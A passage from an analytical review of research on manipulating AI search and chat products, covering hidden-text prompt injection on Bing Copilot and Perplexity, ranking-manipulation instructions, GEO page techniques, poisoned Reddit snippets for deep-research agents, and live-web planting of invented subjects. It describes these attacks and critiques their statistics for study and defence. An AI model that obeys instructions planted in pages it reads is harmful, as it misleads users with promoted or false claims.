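If an untested model in a company's product were a random draw from the same population as SearchGEO's 13, there would be about a 1 in 14 chance that attacks would succeed against it more often than against any of the 13. About 1 in 9 is more realistic, because the 13 come from only eight model families and models in a family tend to resemble one another. In this scaffold, these attacks can therefore roughly be expected to succeed between 0% and a third of the time, but that range is far too wide to serve as the product's success rate.

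Attack results can differ even between closely related models. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable than Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, yet 18 of the 56 attacks that succeeded on Pro failed on Flash. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each case ran only once.

The same model can also behave differently in another scaffold. In SearchGEO's standard setup, forged authority worked about equally well on three models. The researchers then ran the models in OpenClaw's default setup, with a few changes to make the results comparable:

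| Model | Standard setup | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 59.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 11.4% |

The success rate doubled for one model and fell for the other two, so someone who doesn't know a product's setup can't correct for it by lowering the rate by a standard amount. One of the changes was an instruction to search. Without it, MiniMax searched in only 0.3% of cases under OpenClaw, so it would almost never have retrieved the planted pages.

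Testing through a company's developer interface gets closer to the product, but how close depends on the company. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares the two on questions about mental health. GPT-5.4 mini searched in about half of its requests and cited 21 English-language domains, while ChatGPT cited 641. Gemini 3.5 Flash cited 457, close to the 468 cited by Google's AI Overviews. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the Grok platform cited 1.8% of the pages its searches returned, compared with 25.5% for Grok 4.3 in the researchers' own tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares a chat interface and a developer interface on identical prompts. For one set of questions, only 4% of cited addresses appeared in both.

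In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the ChatGPT website's citations from its developer interface and Google results. They ran 80 queries 20 times each on both the website and the developer interface. Together, the developer interface and Google results contained only 28% of the pages that the website cited with the 5.3 Instant setting, and 26% with 5.5 Instant, though they contained about half of the cited sites. Part of the mismatch comes from variation within ChatGPT, because two runs of the same query shared only about 30% of their candidate pages.

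These mismatches concern which pages a product finds and cites. They don't show that the model treats a page differently once it has read it, so a developer-interface test can still be useful evidence about that step. It is poor evidence about whether the product would find the manipulated page and how many other pages would compete with it.

Results about a product also go out of date quickly. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT ran an average of 2.4 searches per answer with 5.2 Instant, 1.1 with 5.3 Instant and 11.8 with 5.4 Thinking, though not on the same set of queries. They collected their data over four months in 2026, and two of the four settings they studied became unavailable before they could finish.

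## Tests on commercial products that are shown the page

In a directed product test, researchers point a commercial product at their own pages, which they can do without knowing its model or scaffold. The company's own software, hidden instructions, model and at least some of its safeguards process the pages. Outsiders can't rebuild that combination in a laboratory, so a successful manipulation is direct evidence that the product, as it was that day, was vulnerable.

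The researchers write a request that names the page or its website, and the page competes only with rivals they have chosen. The request is often unrealistic, since few people who want a camera ask for cameras from one research group's website. Naming the site may also bypass part of the product's protection. A search engine may keep unknown sites out of answers by ranking them low, but this does little to protect a user who asks for such a site by name.

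### Bing and Perplexity in 2024

For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own domain. The pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers told Bing Copilot (Microsoft's search chatbot) and Perplexity to look on that domain. Some pages contained hidden text telling the model to recommend only that page's product.

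The simplest test used two invented cameras. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both. With the hidden text on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. This ratio compares the two cameras after the attack, not one camera before and after. Bing already recommended the attacker's camera every time, so the whole difference came from Bing recommending the other camera less often.

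In a second test, the request listed invented cameras from the researchers' domain alongside real ones from brands such as Fujifilm, Sony and Canon. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that an attack can override brand recognition. That conclusion is fair when the user has already drawn up a shortlist, but an unknown camera would normally have to get onto the list first.

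The wording of the request also mattered. When the user asked for the best camera and the hidden text used nearly the same phrase, the attacker's camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time. With other wordings, this happened 0% to 9% of the time. A real seller has to guess how users will phrase their requests, whereas researchers who write both the request and the page can easily match the two.

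Another test dropped the restriction to a domain. The researchers added a footnote to their lab's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, instructing the model to call GitHub the most reliable source about the lab and to leave out the lab's own website. They then asked the products about the lab. Perplexity, running three different models, read the GitHub page in 23 of 30 trials and made the required statement in all 23. Bing made a similar statement in all five of its trials. The paper counts only the trials in which Perplexity read the page, which gives Perplexity a rate of 100%, compared with 77% over all 30 trials.

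This is the most realistic of their tests, because the manipulated page reached the model through ordinary search. But it was an established page that already ranked near the top for the lab's name, and it had little competition because few other pages describe one research group. A new shop would have neither advantage, though it might not need to rank as high. For popular search topics such as films and stadiums, about half of Bing Copilot's searches included at least one page from outside the top ten of Bing's ordinary results.

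In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) used only real products, collecting manufacturers' pages for eight in each of 50 categories. For each category, they took the product a model ranked lowest and had another model write and revise an instruction to promote it, much as TAP does. When the prompt included the page text, these instructions raised products by an average of 5.00 places on GPT-4 Turbo, or 83% of the distance to first place.

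They then tested Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model for developers. They put the instructions written for GPT-4 Turbo into copies of the pages on their own server, repeating the instruction 15 times across each page, and sent the addresses to the model. The average gain was 2.89 places, or 54% of the distance to first place. This average could mean that every product moved about halfway up, or that half of them went to the top and the others stayed put, so it isn't an attack success rate.

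Pfrommer and colleagues say that their attacks "transfer" to Perplexity. The attack text worked on Perplexity's model, Sonar, without further tuning, even though Perplexity's software fetched and processed the page. The gain was smaller, however, and it is hard to tell why because the model and the page processing changed together. Some of the promoted products may also have had less room to rise, since the product GPT-4 Turbo ranked lowest wasn't always the one Sonar ranked lowest. Nobody tested whether Perplexity's search would have found the pages.

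Nestaas and colleagues did not need this kind of transfer, because they wrote their instructions by hand and tested them directly on the products. In their GitHub test, the result carried over from a request restricted to one site to an ordinary request.

Later studies have mostly changed the design instead of repeating either experiment. For example, Jin and colleagues tested newer models from four companies but gave them the altered Amazon listings as text. The 2024 figures are therefore best treated as a record of the products at that time. Microsoft's current product may also differ because, when Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem in March 2024, the company acknowledged it and said it was building more protection.

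### When every seller attacks

Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when competitors copy the attack. They had Bing and Perplexity choose among four products and varied how many of the four pages contained hidden instructions. A seller who had not yet attacked did better by joining in, however many rivals were already attacking. But when all four attacked, Bing and Perplexity recommended each product less often than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had.

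This is worse for sellers than the shrinking gains that Puerto and colleagues found for page rewriting, where the pages shared a fixed ranking. Recommendation rates can fall for every seller at once, because the product can recommend fewer items or none. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered as one of its models, often declined to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. The pattern generally recurred when real books were competing and with several other models.

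The strength of the incentive on the open web is less clear. All four pages in the experiment were certain to be candidates, and attacking took no effort and carried no penalty. A real seller doesn't know whether the product will read its page, and may lose its place in the search index if the search company notices the hidden text. I expect the incentive to remain where attacks take little effort and are hard to detect, but the experiment doesn't measure the effort or the risk of detection.

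### 450 websites and a doubled share

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger directed test. They built 450 blog websites under a domain they controlled, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. There were nine types of site, with 50 of each. One was a plain baseline, one used an old spam technique that mixes a promotion into copied news, and seven used new techniques, such as cutting the text into shorter paragraphs ("segmented text") or filling the page with likely rewrites of the user's query. The researchers asked each AI search system for a recommendation ten times, with the search restricted to their domain, and counted how often sites of each type appeared.

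The resulting table is easy to misread. Its caption refers to success rates, but each percentage is a technique's share of all the successes on that system. Every row with any successes therefore adds up to 100%, and nine equally good types would get 11.1% each. These are the shares for Perplexity, with the smallest whole numbers of appearances that would produce them:

| Type of site | Share of retrieved sites | Smallest count | Share of sites in the answer | Smallest count |
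|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 7.29% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| Promotion mixed into news | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Rewritten-query stuffing | 19.79% | 19 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Internal links | 10.42% | 10 | 12.5% | 1 |
| More images | 8.33% | 8 | 12.5% | 1 |
| Nested headings | 6.25% | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Segmented text | 28.12% | 27 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Added relevance | 11.46% | 11 | 12.5% | 1 |
| Question-and-answer format | 8.33% | 8 | 0% | 0 |
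| Total | 100% | 96 | 100% | 8 |

The percentages in the last column fit a total of only eight appearances, though the true total could be a multiple of eight. If it was eight, segmented text came first with three. If all nine types were equally good and the eight appearances were distributed among them at random, at least one type would still get three or more about 42% of the time.

Chen and colleagues say that segmented text and rewritten-query stuffing "double the manipulation rate compared to the baseline". This gain is relative. A technique's share would double whether its sites went from appearing in 1% of answers to 2% or from 40% to 80%, and the table doesn't show how often they appeared. The shares also depend on how many of the competing sites use each technique. If all 450 sites had used segmented text, its share would have been 100% even if the system had recommended no more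 sites than before.

Query stuffing also didn't double exposure on every system. The paper reports that it did on five, but in the retrieval rows its share is at least double the baseline's on only four of the seven systems, and 1.7 times the baseline's on a fifth, Storm. On Perplexica, an open-source system, the plain sites did better than the stuffed ones (20.25% against 7.59%). Segmented text did better more consistently. It had the largest share of retrieved sites on five of the seven systems, and that agreement is more convincing than any single row.

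Only two of the seven, Perplexity and Komo, are commercial products. The OpenAI and Google models in the experiment, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, refused to open any of the addresses, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stricter rules on fetching content. The test therefore doesn't show how either model would handle the new techniques. The researchers' separate test of existing spam pages doesn't show this either, because it used older techniques.

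### A Reddit attack that never touched Reddit

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many web searches and write a long report with citations. These agents often draw on pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit discussions, so an attacker might only need to comment on a page the agent already reads.

The researchers tested the attack on three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o mini. Without changing any live pages, they placed a program between each system and its search service, which returned real Google results. Only when the results included the target page did the program add a short promotion for an invented product to the text that the system received.

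This is nearly the reverse of a directed product test. Discovery and the competing pages are real, but the system isn't a commercial product. In the main experiment, with 176 questions on 11 topics, the promotion was about 13 words long and the researchers added it to one page's search snippet:

| System | Search returned the target page | Report named the product, all runs | Report named the product, runs where the page was returned |
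|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the attacker's content in 38% to 51% of cases. Those figures match the last column, which counts mentions rather than citations and covers only the runs where the search found the page. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product. No report named it in the runs where the search missed the page, which makes those runs a useful control.

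Even the lower figures depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. Zhang and colleagues picked each target page from logs of what the same agent had retrieved, which an outsider attacking a closed product couldn't see. They also assumed that the promotion would appear in the search snippet, although the search engine decides which part of a page to show there. A second experiment avoided the snippet assumption by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, three per topic. The reports named the product in 18% to 31% of all runs. Neither experiment tested whether a moderator would delete the comment before the agent read it.

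The researchers tested topics where they expected forum pages to matter, and the results varied widely by topic. When the search returned the page, STORM always named an invented roadside-assistance service but never named an invented cryptocurrency investment. In a later test on 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM received the altered text in 21.5% of runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10%.

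For OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, the study checked only which pages the reports cited. User-generated pages made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but only 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). An agent can read a page without citing it, so both agents may have retrieved more user-generated pages than these counts show. Gemini often cites pages an attacker could edit, but the study did not test whether an edit would change its report.

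404 Media's article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* goes further. It opens by reporting that 13 words can often sway the agents behind ChatGPT, Google's AI search and similar tools. Much later, it explains that the researchers posted nothing on live Reddit and altered the text in a simulation. It doesn't mention that they didn't attack ChatGPT or Google's search. The article also quotes a moderator of one Reddit forum who describes what looks like real promotional spam. This is some evidence that people are attempting such attacks, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

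### Developer interface and consumer product

Researchers often test a company's model through its developer interface, because software can send thousands of requests and record the results. Pfrommer and colleagues tested a Perplexity model this way because the full search tool wasn't available through the interface. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, people publicly disputed whether such tests reveal much about the consumer product.

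The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions from voters. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NPR. About one in three of Claude's answers were. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface, according to McQue's article for NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

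Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and repeating the questions on the website is the right way to answer it. The strength of that check depends on how many questions the testers repeated and how close the two error rates were. Whether the model can search the web also matters. In its own test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of them, but a developer can run the same models without a search tool.

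After some AI companies dismissed its earlier findings because they came from developer interfaces, Proof News tested the same Claude model in 2024 through both the developer interface and the chatbot, and got conflicting answers. It also pointed out that developers' customers receive the answers given through developer interfaces. A developer-interface result can therefore be a real finding about one product but weak evidence about another.

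Even if a product's consumer and developer interfaces had similar error rates, the results of a manipulation test on one might not apply to the other, because the two may read different pages. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compares them on identical shopping questions. ChatGPT's consumer interface mostly showed editorial and review sites, while OpenAI's developer interface leaned towards manufacturers and brands. Google's developer interface showed far more forum and social-media pages than the Gemini app did. A test through the developer interfaces could therefore exaggerate the danger from a manufacturer's page on ChatGPT and from a planted forum comment on Gemini. The model settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

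A citation on the developer interface is also a poor sign that the website will cite the same page. For ChatGPT's 5.3 Instant setting, Jiang and colleagues found that the website cited, on average, only 16.4% of the pages cited through the developer interface. Researchers cannot correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment, because its direction varies with the type of question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* found that the chat interface cited sources more often than the developer interface on questions about social bias (46.8% of answers against 32.2%) but less often on a set of safety questions (60.6% against 73.9%).

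A model's behaviour, as well as its sources, can differ between the chat product and the developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scored harmful and helpful behaviours in long conversations. GPT-4o's harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the developer interface as in the chat product, and the chat product referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat product did worse. These results show that a company's consumer settings can make a model safer or less safe than its developer version, though the conversations didn't involve manipulated pages.

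Some researchers avoid the problem by automating the website. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used software that clicks and types like a user on ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, partly because the websites might filter disinformation more strictly. But the researchers forced every assistant to search, so their results exclude cases where a product would have answered from memory.

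## Tests that publish pages and wait for products to find them

When researchers name a website in their request or force a product to search, they make choices the product would normally make itself. In a live-web test, researchers only publish pages and ask questions, so a planted phrase in the answer shows that the product chose to search, found the page and used it. However, they can't control the competing pages.

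### Twenty-seven articles and ten products

Liu and colleagues tested ten consumer products this way in spring 2026: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and the Chinese products DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. To find out where to publish, they first put 120 questions to each product in March and recorded 17,211 citations. Some products relied heavily on a few sites. Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from its 20 most-cited sites, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. On average, ordinary users could publish on about 13 of a product's 20 most-cited sites.

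For each product, the researchers then picked the most-cited site on which they were able to publish. The products' preferences overlapped, so this came to nine sites, including YouTube, Medium and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. In April, they posted 27 articles, one on each of three subjects to every site:

- an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol"
- an invented split keyboard
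- an opinion on a real question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years

Each article contained markers, such as the name of a nonexistent institute, a report number or a precise percentage. Before publishing, the researchers asked all ten products about the subjects. An invented subject passed only if fewer than 5% of the products made a specific factual claim about it, which with ten products means none. The opinion was about AI and programmers, a subject people had already written a lot about, so for that one the researchers checked that no answer contained the markers. They also searched the web for the markers.

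They then asked each product five questions on each subject every day for a week, and calculated two rates:

- The cite rate is the share of responses that cite at least one planted page.
- The marker appearance rate is the share of responses whose text contains at least one marker, with or without a citation.

Products can cite a page far more often than they repeat its invented claims. Once a product had started citing the pages about the keyboard, 31 of 85 responses cited one, but only 4 contained a marker.

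A marker is useful only if the question doesn't already contain it. The researchers' marker lists include the invented names, which a model could repeat from the question. The researchers seem not to have counted such repeats, since Perplexity's marker rate for the invented concept was zero across 35 responses.

Markers tie an answer to the articles but don't show which of their features mattered. Every article had short paragraphs, a question-and-answer section and signs of authority such as statistics, and the researchers published no plain versions for comparison. The test therefore measures what an ordinary user can achieve by publishing on well-chosen sites, and gives little evidence about whether GEO techniques help. Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably steer arbitrary answers or rankings this way.

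### What each percentage counts

Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a theme park and a snack shop. They posted one article per subject on each of the three sites that had worked best, and asked every product three questions a day for a week. The two experiments produced four figures that a headline might use:

| Figure | What it counts | Question it answers |
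|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 176 of all 1,004 responses in the main test | How often did these products cite a planted page in the first week, across all three subjects? |
| 62.9% | 129 of 205 responses about the invented concept, from the day each product first cited it | Once a product has found the pages, how often does it cite them? |
| 9 of 10 | Further invented subjects with at least one citation or marker | Does publishing usually leave some trace? |
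| 32.4% | 680 of 2,100 responses about those ten subjects | How often did the products cite a planted page in the first week, if the subject was invented? |

Two exclusions raise the cite rate from 17.5% to 62.9%. The first leaves out the keyboard and the opinion. The full schedule allowed 350 responses per subject, and the researchers collected 1,004 of the 1,050 possible responses, so the cite rate for the concept alone was between 37% and 42%. The second leaves out every response from before a product's first citation, along with all responses from DeepSeek and Qwen, which never cited the concept. None of these responses contained a citation, so leaving them out can only raise the rate.

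The same calculation for the opinion and the keyboard gives 16 and 31 citations. Adding the concept's 129 makes 176, the same number as in the full count. The conditional rates are therefore higher only because they divide the same 176 citations by 375 responses instead of 1,004.

The 62.9% is still useful for understanding what happens after a product has found a page, but some of the rates behind it are based on very little data. Yuanbao's cite rate for the concept was 100%, based on five responses, which is one day's questions. None of the five contained a marker.

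The "9 of 10" is weak evidence of how often the method works, because a subject counted as a success if just one of its 210 responses contained a citation. If each response had only a 1% chance of containing one, independently of the others, about 88% of subjects would still be expected to succeed. The nine successful subjects had much higher cite rates, from 22.4% to 58.1%. The tenth, a scented storage box, got no citations, apparently because the products misinterpreted its name.

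The 32.4% figure averages results across 100 pairings of ten subjects with ten products. In 49 pairings, the product cited a planted page at least once, and it did so in about 66% of its responses. In the other 51, it never cited one. A typical user would therefore have seen the planted pages in most answers or in none, depending on the product and the subject. The published 95% interval of 30.4% to 34.4% treats all 2,100 responses as independent. Treating the ten subjects as the sample instead gives an interval of roughly 21% to 44%.

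### Where the planted pages did worse

The opinion article had to compete with a large existing debate, and only three of the ten products cited it. From the first citation on, these three cited a planted page in 18.8% of their responses and repeated a marker in 3.5% (3 of 85). Across all ten products and the whole week, the citation rate for the opinion article was about 5%.

Perplexity and Wenxin cited both the invented concept and the opinion, and both had lower rates for the opinion. Perplexity's rate after first citation fell from 37.1% for the concept to 11.4% for the opinion, and Wenxin's fell from 64.0% to 13.3%. Part of the overall gap between the two subjects could still come from the products, since different ones cited each subject. The drop within Perplexity and Wenxin fits the explanation that existing pages crowd out new ones, as Chang and colleagues found with their test collections.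 But Liu and colleagues note that they can't isolate the cause, because the type of question changed along with the amount of competition. Qwen doesn't fit the pattern, because it cited the opinion and the keyboard but never the concept.

Liu and colleagues take the opinion result as evidence that the effect isn't limited to subjects with little competition. The result does show that the effect can occur on more competitive subjects, but three answers with a marker are too few to support much more.

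DeepSeek cited none of the planted pages in either experiment, although it searches the web and gave citations for 86.7% of the 120 questions in March. Its citations were spread more widely across sites than those of the other nine products, so targeting the sites it cites most may have been less effective, though the experiments didn't test this.

The choice of site also made a large difference. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote two matching articles about each of five real but little-known travel destinations. They put one on a site that the products often cited and the other on a site that the products rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in all five pairs. At best, an article on a rarely cited site appeared only after the researchers had added enough posts to bring the total to 20. At worst, they published 40 posts on their own WordPress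 site, and no product cited any of them within a week.

Publishing more articles on a site that products cite seems to increase citations, but with diminishing returns. The researchers posted between 1 and 20 articles on the Chinese site Sohu about each of six invented gadgets. The gadget with one article received 24 citations and the one with 20 received 128. Each gadget had a different number of articles, so some of the difference may come from the gadgets themselves. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

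### A purchase for $14

GEO vendors sell this kind of publishing as a service, and Liu and colleagues bought it once. They paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote "PedoSAT", an imaging technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated markers that had not appeared in any of the ten products' answers before the purchase.

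The case shows that a customer can pay a vendor and see planted claims in a commercial product's answer within 90 minutes. It involves one vendor, one subject and one product, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't estimate a success rate.

The low price is also less alarming than it sounds because nobody else had written about PedoSAT, so the vendor had no competitors to displace. A clinic or a software company would be paying to get ahead of established pages. The vendor may also have added little beyond convenience, since Doubao cited the researchers' own posts about the invented concept within a day in the main test.

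### What an invented subject leaves out

Testing with invented subjects makes it easier to trace an answer to its source. If nobody else has written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an answer that gives its invented report number almost certainly draws on the planted articles. The test also does little harm, because it involves no real person or company. But the attack is easier when no other pages cover the subject. On a contested query, a planted page has to displace pages that the product already ranks highly, and the model then has to use the planted claims over theirs.

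The invented disease bixonimania shows that how the user asks can matter as much as what the page contains. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up as an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) about it in early 2024. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

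Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, so a search would find little besides the pages about it. A patient would be more likely to describe symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that chatbots given only the symptoms usually suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens and blue light. Neither account gives the number of trials, so we know that chatbots could give this answer but not how often they did.

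It is also unclear how bixonimania got into the answers. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data shapes a model, but some chatbots also search the web. Answers given within months of publication probably came from live search, since companies usually collect training data well before a model's release. Testing the same models with search switched off would have helped settle this. Later answers are even harder to trace, because a peer-reviewed journal article cited the disease as an emerging condition and became a source itself.

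The BBC reporter Thomas Germain ran a simpler test in early 2026. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He had also written a page about traffic officers who were supposedly brilliant at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview named two of his invented officers.

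Germain succeeded, whereas 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site achieved nothing in a week. The results may differ because the WordPress posts described real places that other sites also cover, while Germain chose a subject that no other site covered. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data show no search interest in hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Germain is a working journalist, which may also have helped. Together, the two results don't support any general rule about personal websites.

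Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, in which she came first. The AI product she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. The result is what we would expect if much of Germain's advantage came from having no competitors, but it was one attempt on a different website, not a controlled comparison.

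Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam. The earlier policy, which Search Engine Land quotes, mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The policy doesn't show how much manipulation Google catches.

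Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, tried a harder case, in which an official source contradicted the planted ones. The study comes from Ahrefs, where Makosiewicz works. Ahrefs sells tools for tracking how AI products describe a brand, so it benefits if readers find the results worrying.

He invented a maker of luxury paperweights, Xarumei, built its website and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it, mostly through developer interfaces. He then added an official FAQ to the site, denying various rumours, and planted three fake sources: a blog post, a Reddit thread and a supposed investigation on Medium. The fake sources contradicted the FAQ and one another. When he asked the 56 questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in about 37% to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in under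 7% and cited the FAQ in 84%. Claude continued to say the brand did not exist.

The differences between products are large, but several features of the test make the rates hard to interpret:

- The official answers and the fake sources appeared together, so nobody can tell what the fakes would have achieved alone or how much the denials helped.
- Many of the questions assumed something false, for instance by asking which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights. Such questions can produce false answers without any planted page. Perplexity failed about 40% of them before the fake sources existed, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.
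- The official answers declined to give figures such as sales, while the fake sources gave plenty. Makosiewicz concludes that AI prefers a detailed story to a vague truth, but he didn't test a detailed truth.

He also writes that AI products forced to choose between the two picked fiction "almost every time", but the rates he reports for whole sets of answers are much lower, even for Gemini and Perplexity.

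Xarumei's own website still provides much less competition than the news coverage, reviews and reference works that exist on most contested subjects. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with the news-reliability rating company NewsGuard, used false narratives already in circulation. The chatbots failed less often than search engines, but NPR defined failure differently for each. A chatbot failed if it left a false narrative unchallenged, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. NPR also planted no pages, so its results don't measure how easily someone could manipulate the chatbots, but they do suggest that falsehoods about well-covered subjects get into answers less easily than the hot-dog ranking did.

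Like an invented subject, a new company, a small restaurant or a rumour in its first hours may have only one or two pages about it. An attacker can also get people to ask about an invented subject. A seller could make up a supplement and advertise its name on social media, and only the seller's pages would answer the questions people then asked an AI search system about it. The rates from tests with invented subjects may be a reasonable guide to such queries, but they are a poor guide to a query like "best accounting software".

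### Delays, stored copies and product updates

A live-web result also depends on when the researchers look. Liu and colleagues followed their 27 articles for 15 days. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day after publication, but ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days to build up citations, so a two-day test would have recorded a failure for ChatGPT.

Products can also keep citing a page after it is deleted. The researchers deleted all the articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the concept on days 12 to 15, and several other products kept a few citations. Qwen cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, and Yuanbao and Doubao cited them after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the products were using stored copies or search indexes that had not yet been updated. Deleting a page is therefore a poor way to check whether it caused an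 answer, because the answer may persist even if it did. For the same reason, researchers who plant a false claim can't immediately withdraw it from users.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how AI services store pages. Between September and November 2026, they put test pages containing secret codes on their own servers, gave the services the addresses and logged every request. They asked about one code on a page and later about another. If the service gave the second code without requesting the page again, it must have kept a copy.

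OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the company behind Grok) all reused copies of pages through their developer interfaces, even when the second question came from a different customer's account. The ChatGPT and Claude apps did the same. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the change after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could stay out of date for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers still used the old one.

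These tests gave the services an address, so they concern stored pages rather than search indexes, and they didn't include Doubao's app. They still show how a manipulation test can go wrong. If a researcher puts up a manipulated page, asks some questions and then replaces it with a neutral version at the same address, the product may answer from the manipulated copy both times, which would hide a real effect. Using a separate address for each version avoids this, because the services treated different addresses as different pages. Asking from several accounts doesn't give independent readings if the accounts share one copy of the page.

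A short technical fault can have a similar effect. After a page failed to load once, Anthropic's service didn't request it again for the rest of the test (up to about 11 hours), even though the researchers had fixed the page. Someone testing a planted page could easily mistake this for resistance to manipulation.

Companies may change their products in the middle of a study, so the results can depend on when the tests are run. Web pages can carry a "no-store" setting, an instruction to software not to keep a copy. Anthropic's service ignored the setting in tests on 7 and 15 October. From 17 October, it fetched a new copy of the researchers' no-store pages for every question.

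The hot-dog test shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has fixed a problem. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google no longer named Germain, and ChatGPT offered a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, ChatGPT attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source. But The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item dated 24 February, reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Both reports could be accurate, because the answer may depend on the wording of the question and on where and when it is asked.

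Even a lasting change wouldn't prove that Google or OpenAI had improved its safeguards. By then, many online articles explained the hoax, and an unchanged product could have given the new answer by drawing on them. To test for a fix, researchers need a new invented subject that nobody has written about.

A live-web result should therefore come with the following details:

- when the researchers published the pages, and when they changed or removed them
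- when they asked each round of questions, and when the page first appeared in an answer
- which product they used, including the model or setting it displayed
- whether they used the website, the app or a developer interface, and in which country and language
- the exact wording of the questions

Jiang and colleagues found that even within ChatGPT, settings differ widely in how many searches they run. That could greatly change a planted page's chances of being found, so a report of a test needs to give the setting as well as the product's name.

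In the main test by Liu and colleagues, ten consumer products cited planted pages in 17.5% of their responses to questions on three subjects during one week in April 2026. That rate is specific to those dates, those subjects and the choice of sites, so it does not describe AI search in general. Liu and colleagues expect the percentages and their ranking of products to change over time. They consider another finding more durable, that products concentrate their citations on particular sites, many of which let almost anyone publish.

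## What failed attacks show about a product's safety

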